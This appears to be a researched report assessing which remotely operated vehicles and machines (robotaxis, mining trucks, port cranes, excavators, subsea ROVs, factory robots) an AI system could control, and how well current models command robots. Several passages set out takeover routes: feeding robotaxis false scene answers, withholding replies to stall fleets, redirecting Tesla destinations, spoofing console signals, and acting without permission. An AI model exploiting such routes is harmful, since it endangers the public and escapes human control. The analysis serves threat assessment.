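Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely. Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, with remote operators there and in Palo Alto, California. Tesla wrote that the operators may change a car's path, and may also send commands to nudge it forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems, or change its destination.

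Operators drive the car directly only as a last resort. They can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Another passage in the same letter requires the car to be stationary when the operator takes over. The system also limits acceleration, and it checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before accepting commands. Tesla's software assigns each operator a car, so operators do not choose their own.

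At 10 mph a car covers about 270 metres in a minute, enough to clear a junction or to block one. The energy in a collision rises with the square of the speed,

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

so a Tesla at its remote limit has 25 times the energy of a Waymo car creeping along at 2 mph, and about a twelfth of what it would have at 35 mph. That could still injure a pedestrian.

An operator may be able to send the car farther by changing its destination than by steering it remotely. Steering is difficult and covers 270 metres a minute, whereas a car given a new destination drives itself there at normal traffic speed. The software is unlikely to reject the command, since it is designed to take people to the addresses they request. Tesla's letter lists this command in four words and gives no speed limit for it.

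### Remote driving at road speed

Vay, a company from Berlin, has built its business on remote driving at ordinary road speeds, which none of the seven companies allows. In its Las Vegas service, which opened in 2024, a remote driver brings an empty car to a customer, who then drives it like any rental car. Afterwards a remote driver takes it away. The remote driver sits at a station with a steering wheel, pedals and screens, and supplies nearly all of the skill, so the car doesn't need to be able to drive itself.

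Chinese robotaxi companies seem to combine self-driving software with remote driving. McNamara's letter contrasts Waymo with American and Chinese companies that, he implies, use teleoperation. In 2020, Baidu presented a system that let an operator at a mock driver's seat take over a robotaxi through a 5G link. According to a commentary quoted by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule.

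A competitor's remark, an old product launch and a second-hand quotation are weak evidence of how these fleets work today. But if there is one operator for every three cars, the cars must drive themselves most of the time, because one person can't steer three at once, and the operator must be there in case one fails.

### How many cars does one person cover?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the only fleet and staffing figures detailed enough to work with. On 17 February 2026 the company had about 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines, in two cities, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. So the number of cars per assistant is

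$$\frac{3000}{70} \approx 43$$

The number of cars on the road per assistant is lower, because the fleet of 3,000 includes cars that are charging, parked or under repair. Waymo reported over four million miles of driving a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If a car averages 15 mph in city traffic, including stops (an assumption, since Waymo does not publish the figure), about 1,600 cars are driving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant.

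Nobody could steer 23 cars at once, so the numbers do rule out the idea that Waymo's cars are remote-controlled in secret. The commentary in Human Progress goes further and takes the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking anyone. The ratio doesn't prove that. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet gives about 400,000 rides in that time, which leaves up to

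$$\frac{11{,}760 \times 3600}{400{,}000} \approx 106 \text{ seconds}$$

of an assistant's time for each ride. At ten seconds per answer, every ride could include ten answers. The real number is probably much smaller, because assistants also spend time waiting, filling in reports and talking to police. But only Waymo knows it, and Waymo, like the other six, would not tell Markey.

The fleet has grown since. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing a report by Semafor, put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, with plans for 8,000 by the end of the year. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, each would cover 57 cars. If it kept to the February ratio instead, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants at a time. McNamara expects requests per mile to go on falling, so the number will probably be lower than that. (Stumpf also writes that Waymo needs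 teleoperators to steer its cars out of traffic jams, which contradicts McNamara's letter. The letter is the better source on this point, and the episode in Austin fits it.)

The other six companies did not give Markey their fleet sizes. Stumpf notes that Tesla has far fewer robotaxis than Waymo. Tesla is the American company that admits to remote driving, while Waymo's remote staff mostly answer questions.

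### The car that passed a school bus

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating it and has published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

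Just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane between them. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. Then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

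The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the incident as grounds for doubting the companies, and the sequence of events supports that. A car that had correctly stopped received false information and then made an illegal and dangerous manoeuvre. Markey's staff also suggest that the assistant may have had no US driving licence, or may have seen an outdated picture because of delay on the link. Neither explanation fits well. The assistant was in Michigan, whereas the licence complaint concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines. A picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene, since four cars had gone past between the Waymo car's stop and the assistant's answer.

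The type of question probably mattered more. The software can check a path that an assistant proposes, because an obstacle in the path will show up on the car's own sensors. But when the software sends a question about whether a bus's signals are active, its own reading is uncertain, so it has little to check the answer against, and a confident "No" from a person may settle the question.

If that is right, the companies' assurance is fairly believable when the danger is a collision, but much less so when avoiding the danger depends on understanding a signal or gesture. A car can detect a cyclist, but it may need a person to tell it whether a stop signal is active, or whether a police officer is waving at it or at somebody else. An operator who wanted to make a car drive dangerously would therefore have a better chance by lying about the scene than by proposing a path into an obstacle.

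Waymo's cars also had a fault of their own with school buses, which complicates the case. The company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because a defect could make them pass a bus after slowing or stopping. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. On 9 November 2026 the US road safety regulator began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

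So the car in Austin might have driven on even without the wrong answer, as others apparently did. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its account, which describes a remote answer only in this incident. The incident shows that a dangerous manoeuvre can follow wrong advice without the software preventing it, but not how often this happens.

Cars also act on remote instructions after a crash. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, it stopped in the traffic lane. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The advice was sensible, and the car followed it.

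### When nobody answers

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they first send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that this worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about five in the afternoon the requests rose far above the usual volume, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Just before six, Waymo suspended its ride service.

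In the eleven hours from noon, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo staff or others had to retrieve the rest manually. The 1,593 stops include cars stuck in ordinary traffic and cars waiting for unrelated reasons, so the count overstates the problem at the dark signals. Waymo also knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move.

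The companies stress that their vehicles are safe without a remote person, and nothing that happened in San Francisco contradicts this, but a car that stops safely at a junction is still in the way of other traffic. This suggests that an AI system with the assistants' accounts could hold up some of the cars without any skill, simply by not replying to their requests. It would have to wait for a day when many cars needed confirmation, and the effect would end once staff noticed and parked the fleet.

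Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dead traffic signals. Zoox monitors how busy its tacticians are and can reduce the number of robotaxis in service if too few tacticians are available to help.

### What an AI could do in each seat

An AI system replacing one of these operators could issue only the commands available to that operator. The table assumes that the companies have described their systems accurately and that the AI has a valid account.

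| Operator's seat | The AI could get the vehicle to | The AI could not |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Act on a suggestion, if the truck finds a safe way | Steer, brake or accelerate |
| May Mobility | Go outside its pre-approved behaviour, once the software agrees | Set its speed, steering or path |
| Motional, Zoox | Follow a suggested path | Make it proceed against a hazard it detects |
| Nuro | Resolve an unclear situation in a particular way | Drive it directly |
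| Waymo assistant | Accept a false fact about the scene, or follow a proposed path | Pick a car, or start the exchange |
| Waymo Event Response Team | Also creep forward at 2 mph from a stop | Drive it at road speed |
| Tesla | Go to a new destination, unlock its doors, or drive at up to 10 mph | Take the wheel above 2 mph |
| Vay | Go wherever a remote driver could take it | Rely on the car to do the driving |

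The Waymo assistant's job seems the easiest for a general-purpose AI model to take over. It consists largely of looking at pictures and answering questions about them, and the car can wait some seconds for the reply. Waymo trains people for the job on recordings of real events and measures their accuracy and speed, and it could train and test a model the same way. The job of Vay's remote drivers seems the hardest to take over, because a car at 30 mph travels 13 metres every second. A model that took three seconds to reply would be steering with a picture from 40 metres back.

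The companies' safeguards may also not anticipate that an AI replacing the remote assistants could make the same mistake in many cars. Seventy people make different mistakes, and the wrong answer in Austin directly affected one car. Copies of a single model in all 70 seats could misread the same kind of bus the same way every time. A deliberate lie would reach every car just as easily. Each car would still check each answer separately, but if the cars all lack the same piece of information, the checks could all fail together.

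Some staff at Waymo can control a whole fleet, which none of the seats in the table can do. When the company closed its service during the San Francisco power cut, staff began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot. They can now also mark an entire region as blacked out, which gives every car there the same information and reduces the number of questions it sends. These are goal commands to hundreds of vehicles at once. Markey asked about the staff who help individual cars, so the companies' letters contain little about who can send such commands or how a car would respond to a false one.

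## Which industrial machines are run from remote consoles?

In Perth, Western Australia, a controller at the mining company Rio Tinto supervises about 25 driverless trucks at once, much as Waymo's assistants share a pool of cars. Each truck can haul 300 tonnes of rock, and the mines are about 1,500 kilometres to the north. Some container ports, building sites and offshore oil fields also have machines run from remote consoles, but their operators often control a single machine with joysticks.

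### Trucks, drills and trains in the Pilbara

Rio Tinto has 17 iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. According to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, whose figures appear to date from 2024, the company's control centre in Perth guides more than 360 self-driving trucks, nearly 40 drills and a mostly autonomous railway. Its staff also control equipment at processing plants and ports.

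The trucks follow preset courses. Lasers and radars at the front and rear detect obstacles, so if a rock falls off one truck, the next one stops. The controllers coordinate and monitor the trucks but do not steer them, so this is closer to goal command than to remote driving. The trucks can be overcautious, and the BBC's reporter saw a couple of them stopped by a rough road. They can also miss real dangers. Robin Burgess-Limerick, who studies human factors in mining at the University of Queensland, told the BBC that trucks had lost traction on wet roads and needed to detect moisture better. He also warned that the work can overwhelm controllers. An AI system might cope better with the workload, but it would have the same trouble with a wet road that the truck had not detected.

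The reporter toured the mine in an ordinary company car with a driver. The car carried a high-accuracy GPS unit that sent its position to the mine's computer system, and before it entered the trucks' zone a controller confirmed by radio that it was visible there. The system then drew a virtual bubble around the car, and trucks slowed down or stopped to keep clear of it. A touch screen in the car showed the other vehicles and the routes the trucks were about to take, and an emergency button could stop the system. But the person at the wheel did the driving, and the BBC describes no way for Perth to take over. Many construction and mining machines have a simpler link that only reports data to the owner, such as their location, fuel level and engine hours. A count of "connected" machines would therefore greatly overstate how many bodies are available. (A machine that takes no remote commands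 can still affect the others. A false position report could presumably stop a truck for a car that was not there.)

The drills need a little more supervision than the trucks. The University of Sydney, which developed drill automation with Rio Tinto, says that one operator can run up to four drills and that they can drill a whole pattern of holes without human intervention. At Gudai-Darri, one of Rio Tinto's newer mines, a controller in Perth directs the entire truck fleet and may sit beside someone operating a drill.

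Other jobs in the same centre are much more hands-on. An older Rio Tinto article, *Gamers become miners*, describes a plant operator who crushes rocks in the Pilbara from a console like a video gamer's, with eight large screens. By contrast, operators mostly watch the ore trains. On the first autonomous delivery, in July 2018, three locomotives took about 28,000 tonnes of ore more than 280 kilometres to port while people in Perth monitored the journey, according to Rio Tinto. The BBC reported a serious accident in which an autonomous train hit a broken-down one that workers were repairing, though the workers got clear before the impact.

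Excavators, loaders and bulldozers still had human operators when the BBC visited, and Rio Tinto was retraining some of its truck drivers for those jobs. An AI system doing the truck controller's job could therefore send trucks around the mine but would need people to load them.

The BBC does not name the network that carries the commands. They must travel 1,500 kilometres over a long-distance link and then, because the trucks move, over a wireless network at the mine. Mining companies commonly build private site networks, which serve only their own machines and staff. To reach a truck on such a network, an outsider first has to get into the company's systems, either at the mine or at the control centre, because the truck is not directly visible on the internet.

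Rio Tinto runs a large share of the world's self-driving haul trucks, which are still few. The research company GlobalData, cited by the BBC, put the total at more than 2,000, about four times as many as four years earlier. Most came from Caterpillar or Komatsu. International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025) reported that Caterpillar had 690 in operation at the end of 2024, up from 100 in 2017, and wanted to triple that number by 2030. The target looks realistic, because it requires growth of about 20% a year and the fleet had been growing by about 32% a year. Komatsu (2026) commissioned its 1,000th very large autonomous truck in April 2026, at a gold mine in Nevada. That total includes every such truck since the company's first commercial system in 2008, so some may no longer be working.

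### Cranes at Fremantle, Busan and Hamburg

The port operator DP World plans to move the drivers of four quay cranes at Fremantle, near Perth, from their cabins to an office. Quay cranes move containers between ship and shore. These four are 50 metres high and can lift about 75 tonnes. Their drivers now sit 38 metres up, in cabins with glass walls and floors. Each driver would instead work at a desk inside or next to the terminal, using live video and controls that copy those in the cabin.

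The dockers' union argued that operating DP World's cranes remotely was automation, which under its agreement with the company would have required months of negotiation. The Federal Court of Australia ruled in *DP World (Fremantle) Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union* (2026) that this requirement did not apply. DP World had told the court that the driver would keep overall control of the crane. Vertikal's *A win for remote crane operation* (2026) reports that the company already has 22 cranes operating similarly at Busan, in South Korea, and that the plan removes no drivers' jobs.

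Moving crane drivers from the cabin to a desk matters for AI even if their job stays the same, because DP World would be installing most of the equipment that an AI operator would need. A driver in the cabin can look through the glass, so the crane does not need cameras showing everything below it. At the desk, the driver sees only through cameras and sensors, and every movement of the joystick is sent to the crane as a signal.

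HHLA planned to bring the first three remote-controlled quay cranes at its Altenwerder terminal in Hamburg into full operation in February 2026 and to replace all 14 quay cranes there by 2030, according to Port Technology's *HHLA to launch remote-controlled cranes at CTA*. The new cranes automate parts of loading and unloading and use cameras to read the containers' identification numbers. Operators control them entirely from the terminal's office building, and about 70 have trained for this on a simulator. The first three cranes are at work, according to HHLA's *Three additional remote controlled container gantry cranes for CTA*. HHLA has also converted an older crane, which loads trains, so that an operator can run it from either the cabin or a remote desk, according to Railvolution's *Remote-controlled rail handling at Container Terminal Altenwerder* (2026).

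In Panama in December 2010, the engineering company ABB tested what MarineLink calls the world's first remotely controlled quay crane. Two years later, ABB had orders for 41 in Rotterdam and Dubai. ABB says quay cranes still usually need one operator each because so much of the work requires manual intervention. The cranes that stack containers in the yard are far more automated, so one person can supervise about 25 of them and mostly deals with exceptions.

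Crane operators at Fremantle and Hamburg work at or beside the terminal, so their commands don't have to leave the port's network. Quay cranes also run on rails, which makes it practical to connect them by cable. An AI system would need either a new connection into the port from a distant data centre or a computer inside the port to run on.

### Caterpillar's two ways to work an excavator

Caterpillar sells two kinds of remote control for construction machines under the name Cat Command. One is a portable console that hangs from a shoulder harness, for operators within sight of the machine. Operators who can't see the machine directly use a station with a seat, screens and the controls of a cab.

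The portable console works over a short-range radio link, at 900 megahertz or 2.4 gigahertz, from up to 400 metres away. ForConstructionPros' *Caterpillar rolls out Cat Command remote control for excavators* notes that it needs no communications equipment on the site, which suits emergencies. According to Construction Equipment Guide, the excavator stops moving if the radio link drops, if the operator presses the shutdown switch or if the console tilts more than 45 degrees, as it would if the operator fell over. The tilt rule would be no use against software that imitated the console's signals, because software can report whatever angle it likes. (Researchers have found security flaws in some industrial radio controllers, but exploiting one would still take a transmitter near the site.)

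Caterpillar's Cat Command system lets operators run construction machines from a station hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. *Cat Command extends large excavator reach*, an Australian trade article, says that only the network's capabilities limit the distance. For *Cat Command*, an article in Compact Equipment, a journalist sat in a trailer in an Ohio car park and operated an excavator, a bulldozer and a wheel loader in North Carolina and Arizona. ForConstructionPros' *Caterpillar expands Cat Command remote control and semiautonomous offerings* reports that visitors to a trade show could try machines between 800 and 3,700 kilometres away.

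These were the manufacturer's demonstrations, so they are good evidence that the link works but weak evidence about ordinary building sites. Equipment World's *Why is Cat's Command Station such an important innovation* says the station is not meant for typical earthmoving. It is better suited to work that would put a person in danger. Operators at one river terminal, for instance, use the stations to run excavators that unload barges and ships' holds. There are therefore probably few stations compared with the number of Caterpillar machines at work.

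The operator directly controls the digging, lifting and movement of the tracks. The machine does little by itself, although a bulldozer can control its own traction and steady its blade. An AI system at this console would need much more skill than one at Rio Tinto's truck desk, because it would have to judge from video where the bucket was and how the soil was behaving. It would also have far more freedom, since an excavator can dig up whatever is within its reach, while a mining truck follows planned roads.

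Caterpillar's *Cat Command Remote Control for Construction* describes the station's link only as network-based. The link could be a private network when the office is on the site. The Ohio demonstration must have used a cross-country connection, and a customer who wants that arrangement has to make the machine reachable from outside the site.

### Underwater vehicles piloted from shore

Offshore companies inspect and repair pipelines and wellheads with remotely operated vehicles, or ROVs. A cable from a ship supplies the ROV with power and carries back its camera images. The larger work-class vehicles also have mechanical arms. Pilots have traditionally worked from the ship. The vehicle can usually hold its depth and heading automatically, while the pilot steers it around the structure and operates the arms.

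Some pilots of remotely operated vehicles (ROVs) now work on land instead of on a ship. In 2026 the Norwegian company DeepOcean completed a job at the Idun Nord field in the Norwegian Sea, led by a team based entirely onshore. James (2026), in *DeepOcean Completes First Remote Subsea Intervention & Onshore Leadership Milestone*, writes that the onshore centre controlled a work-class ROV while people on the ship handled a second one. Offshore's *ROV operations advancing through remote execution and newbuild investment* says the centre, in the town of Haugesund, "supervised" the first ROV, which may mean only that it gave instructions to a pilot on the ship. In that case, an AI in Haugesund would be instructing a person, not moving a machine.

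In a trial by Canada's Marine Institute, an instructor in Newfoundland flew a work-class ROV around an underwater platform off Trondheim, Norway, more than 4,000 kilometres away. He found the vehicle's response "almost instantaneous". This single demonstration took six months to prepare, but it shows that a pilot need not be in the same country as the vehicle.

The signal to an ROV normally goes from the shore to the ship and then down the cable. SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, reports that the manufacturer Forum Energy Technologies offers the shore-to-ship link by wire, 4G or satellite, and had proved the idea by 2010. Of the four kinds of machine, ROVs therefore have the clearest evidence of control over public mobile or satellite networks.

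It is hard to judge how common shore-based control of ROVs has become. *Study of advantages and disadvantages of shore based ROV operations*, published by Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, calls it "common practice" for ROVs on inspection and repair ships, but says most other arrangements, such as launching ROVs from uncrewed boats or keeping them in garages on the seabed, were still in trials. Offshore's *Boskalis achieves first remote ROV deployment at Aberdeen center* reports that the Dutch company made its first deployment from the centre only in 2026, after 18 months of work and a £40 million investment. The Norwegian description probably fits Norway better than the rest of the industry. In either case, the ROV still depends on a ship, whose crew could haul it up if they objected to what it was doing.

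### One operator, several machines

The number of machines that one person can handle is a rough guide to how much the machines do by themselves.

| Console | Machines per operator | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto's truck desk | About 25 at once | BBC |
| Automated yard cranes | About 25 at once | ABB |
| Rio Tinto's drill desk | Up to 4 at once | University of Sydney |
| Quay crane desk | Usually 1 | ABB |
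| Caterpillar's station | Up to 5, one at a time | *Cat Command extends large excavator reach* |

The desks at the top of the table would probably be the easiest for an AI system to take over. A language model can receive a truck's position, course and status as text, and the truck keeps itself on the road while the model writes a reply. A controller of 25 trucks also commands far more machinery than a crane driver. But the trucks can do only a few things, so most of the controller's power is in sending them to the wrong place or stopping them all.

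Caterpillar's station lets one person switch among five machines without leaving the seat, for example from a loader in Arizona to an excavator in Illinois, but the machine left behind stands idle. Five copies of an AI model could in principle run all five at the same time, if Caterpillar's system accepted five operators.

### Would one console work on another maker's machines?

Switching machines is fairly easy as long as they all come from one supplier. According to Construction Equipment Guide, the user can move the portable console from one Caterpillar machine to another that has the system by changing a small radio-frequency identification chip. In *Automation Retrofits* (2024), the crane manufacturer Konecranes advertises operating stations that can switch between cranes, so that one operator can serve several in a shift.

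Changing suppliers takes engineering work. Power Progress' *Caterpillar surpasses 3 billion tonnes hauled autonomously* reported that Caterpillar's haulage system runs on some other brands of mining equipment, but those trucks must first be fitted with the system. Forum Energy Technologies' new remote station works with the company's own ROV control software, and older vehicles that already run that software can be upgraded to use the station, according to Marine Technology News. Remota, which runs ROVs from a shore centre in Norway, can serve several ships in a day, but each ship needs extra equipment first.

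So an AI developer with permission to use all four kinds of machine would face four separate projects:

- For mining trucks, the developer would need an interface to the software that assigns routes and tracks vehicles, along with the map of each mine. Cameras would matter less.
- For a quay crane, the AI would need the video streams and the crane's sensor readings, and a program that produced the signals of the driver's joysticks. Someone would have to tune it for each crane's size and for the way loads swing.
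- A Caterpillar station already gives several kinds of machine one set of controls, so a single connection might cover all of them. The AI would still have to learn that the same lever does different things on an excavator and a bulldozer.
- For an ROV, the developer would need access to the pilot's software and the video link, plus the cooperation of the ship.

The work looks moderate for a company that owns the machines and has the supplier's help. It would be much harder for an AI acting without permission, which would have to work out an undocumented system while people were using it. But once one connection to a supplier's system works, it could be copied, with local changes, to other sites that use the same system. Caterpillar's 690 trucks, for example, are spread over many mines, each with its own network and map, but they share one haulage system.

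### Software that takes over the operator's tasks

Unions and companies already argue about AI at these workplaces, though not always about AI operating the machines. In July 2026 the Maritime Union of Australia began an advertising campaign saying that DP World planned to replace skilled workers with "AI and automation". According to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (2026), the union was referring to automated trucks at the company's four Australian terminals and a trial of software that decides workers' shifts. Neither would use an AI model to operate cranes from a driver's desk. The union has an interest in making the plans sound alarming.

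The cranes at Hamburg are a better example of software taking over a console operator's work in 2026. They automatically do parts of each loading cycle that a driver would once have done by hand, and the operator does the rest. Port Technology calls this automation and doesn't mention a general-purpose AI model. The software also runs in the crane's own control system, unlike the distant agent that Isola imagined.

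These two routes affect each other. If a crane can already pick up a container once someone has chosen it, an AI at the console needs to know which container to choose, but doesn't need to know how to stop a 30-tonne load from swinging. At the time of the BBC's visit, Komatsu and Caterpillar were developing excavators, loaders and bulldozers that work without operators, and success would make some of the hardest consoles easier to operate.

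### Five million factory robots

Factories have far more robots than mines or ports, but it would be a mistake to count them as machines ready for remote operation. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the total at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year. That is about 2,500 for every self-driving mining truck in GlobalData's count.

A typical factory robot is an arm bolted to the floor that repeats a programmed sequence of movements thousands of times, such as moving a welding torch along a car door. The production line delivers each door to the same spot, so the arm may have no camera to locate it. The arm would not detect a person either, so the factory puts it behind a fence with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. Nobody steers the arm from a console, so an AI could not control it by taking over an operator's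 job.

The robots can be given new tasks, however. The International Federation of Robotics follows an international standard that defines an industrial robot as "automatically controlled" and "reprogrammable". An AI system with access to the engineering software could in principle write and load a new program, but that takes a programmer's access instead of an operator's. The arm could then ruin car doors or damage its own tools, but it could only reach what was inside its fence.

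The difference between factory robots and machines run from remote consoles may shrink. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* describes efforts to connect factory machinery with ordinary business computing, and a growing use of AI to let robots work independently in complex surroundings. A robot that has cameras and receives its tasks over a network is much more like Rio Tinto's trucks than like a welding arm. The federation's total of 5 million does not separate the two kinds.

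## How well do general AI models control robots in tests?

Giving a factory arm a new task takes a programmer, and general-purpose AI models are now good programmers. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 connected to a robot dog, read its sensors and wrote software to drive it in under ten minutes. But it could not get the robot to complete its assigned task of pushing a beach ball back to its starting place. In many tests of general-purpose models, the software works and the plan is sensible, but the robot fails when it has to touch something.

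### Programming a robot dog

Opus 4.7 was repeating tasks that people had attempted less than a year earlier. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. They worked in two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Both teams connected to the robot's camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), wrote a program for driving the robot, and plotted where it had been. These four tasks took the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361. Anthropic had also tried Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, on its own, but it got stuck on connecting to the robot.

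Opus 4.7 did the same four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds. Ilie and colleagues ran three trials, and the times varied little except on a fifth task, detecting the ball in the camera picture. Only the team with Claude had finished that task, and it took 264 minutes to do all five. The model averaged 12 minutes 7 seconds for the five. The researcher in the room plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task.

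The human times come from beginners. The team without Claude discarded the easiest way of connecting after reading bad advice online, and the organisers eventually took pity and gave it a hint. A professional who programs these robots would presumably need far less than three hours. Still, the result matters for the idea of ready-made bodies. Each make of robot has its own way of connecting, and finding it cost the team without Claude its whole morning. An AI that needs only minutes could move from one unfamiliar machine to another without waiting for an engineer to write an interface. (Anthropic had already arranged the access, by plugging in the cable.)

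Fetching the ball was harder. Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball but couldn't control its pushes well enough to bring it back. The operator has to notice that the ball has rolled off course, work out what was wrong with the last push, and change the next one. People with a hand controller learned to do this after some practice, but neither human team managed to write a program that did it. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked, so the robot was physically capable of the task.

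The robot dog did not reject bad commands. During the contest between human teams, the team with Claude told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

### Setting the joints directly

Berman and colleagues published a much broader study in July 2026, with twelve models from several companies. The bodies were a real Go2, simulated versions of the Go2 and G1, a simulated arm, and toy machines such as a pendulum. A model could set forces or joint movements step by step, or write a Python program that set them. It could also train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to raise a score, or send commands to a policy that someone else had trained.

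The average score across nearly all of these tests ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The average combines tasks as different as balancing a pendulum and putting a plate on a stove, so it is useful for ranking the models but isn't a success rate. It also doesn't show how much the results depended on the level of command.

At the lowest level, where the model controls the joints directly, the researchers paused the simulator while the model prepared each command. Otherwise, a legged robot would have fallen long before the command arrived. These scores therefore estimate what a much faster model might do, and a current model connected to a real robot is unlikely to match them.

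Even with the clock stopped, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Newer models were somewhat better at keeping it upright once it was standing. The robot dog was easier. Three Claude models wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. But when the robot started some trials on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

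An agent that cannot balance a robot itself might be able to train a policy that can. Berman and colleagues gave the models four hours, a graphics processor and control over the scoring rule. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview most consistently produced competent policies for the robot dog, but no model trained a policy that could make the humanoid stand up.

Results on the toy machines suggest that newer models do better because they learn more from failed attempts. The toy machines included a pendulum and TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game that the researchers invented so that no model could have seen it in training. On these two, old and new models did about equally well at the first attempt, except for Mythos Preview, which often started well on the pendulum. The newer models pulled ahead on later attempts by changing whatever had failed. A simulator can be reset instantly, but an AI that has just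 gained control of a real quay crane may not get a second attempt.

Errors matter less for an arm fixed to a table, because a badly set joint makes it miss instead of fall. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, completed 20% of simulated arm tasks by setting joint positions directly, in three runs of 20 tasks. That was 23.3 percentage points below the study's baseline for the same model. So Astra can control an arm through joint commands to some extent, but its skill with arms probably comes mostly from something else.

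### Moving a robot's hand

One level up, the model commands the hand and other software works out how the joints should move. In the Anthropic study, each command had seven numbers, matching the seven movements that Goertz considered the minimum for general handling. The models received pictures of the scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and attempted 40 tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated kitchen problems. The researchers did not pause the simulator this time, because an arm stays where it is while waiting for a command. Mythos Preview had the highest success rate, with 11 successes in 200 attempts (5.5%). Many models never succeeded.

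A small tool made a large difference. Berman and colleagues added a red X that the model could move around the picture from the gripper's camera, and that returned the object under it and its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects contain much the same information, yet they hardly helped. This suggests that the model had mostly lacked exact positions, and that it could use one number more easily than a picture full of approximate ones. (A simulator stores the position of every object. On a real robot the cursor would need a depth camera and object-recognition software, which both make mistakes.)

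The 5.5% figure went out of date within about two months, when Astra appeared and people outside the AI companies began trying it on robot arms. None of them repeated Anthropic's tests exactly, but several tested much the same abilities. One was Robocurve, a two-person company that tests AI models on real robots. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* says that, before Astra, the company had found Claude Fable 5 capable of simple tasks with a pair of arms, sometimes beating a specialised VLA. In Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Robocurve's co-founder Jay Chooi reports a "huge jump" in success at placing a block in a bowl, from 5% with Fable 5 to 95% with Astra.

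*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 trials of Astra, in simulation and on real hardware. Astra chose how far to move and turn the hand and how wide to open the gripper, then received new pictures and a report of how far the hand had ended up from its target. In simulation, another tool reported whether the task was complete, so Astra could keep trying after a near miss, but that signal would not be available in a real kitchen.

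*MotorMind* (2026), from the University of Illinois, comes closest to putting an AI in the teleoperator's role. A general-purpose model watches the arm, issues a movement and corrects it based on the result, with no separately trained robot policy. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on LIBERO-PRO, a variant of the kitchen tasks, compared with at most 13.3% for earlier methods of this kind. With the scenes altered, its success rate was 53.8%.

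| Arm test | Model | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 40 tasks, simulated | Mythos Preview | 5.5% | Berman and colleagues |
| LIBERO-PRO, simulated | General-purpose model with MotorMind | 66.7% | *MotorMind* |
| RoboTwin 2.0, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | 76.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| RoboDojo, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | 26.92% | Zhou and colleagues |
| LIBERO-GeoMotion, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | 11.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
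| Simple and constrained tasks, real arm | GPT-6 Astra | 40% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Block into a bowl | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | Chooi, in Understanding Robots |

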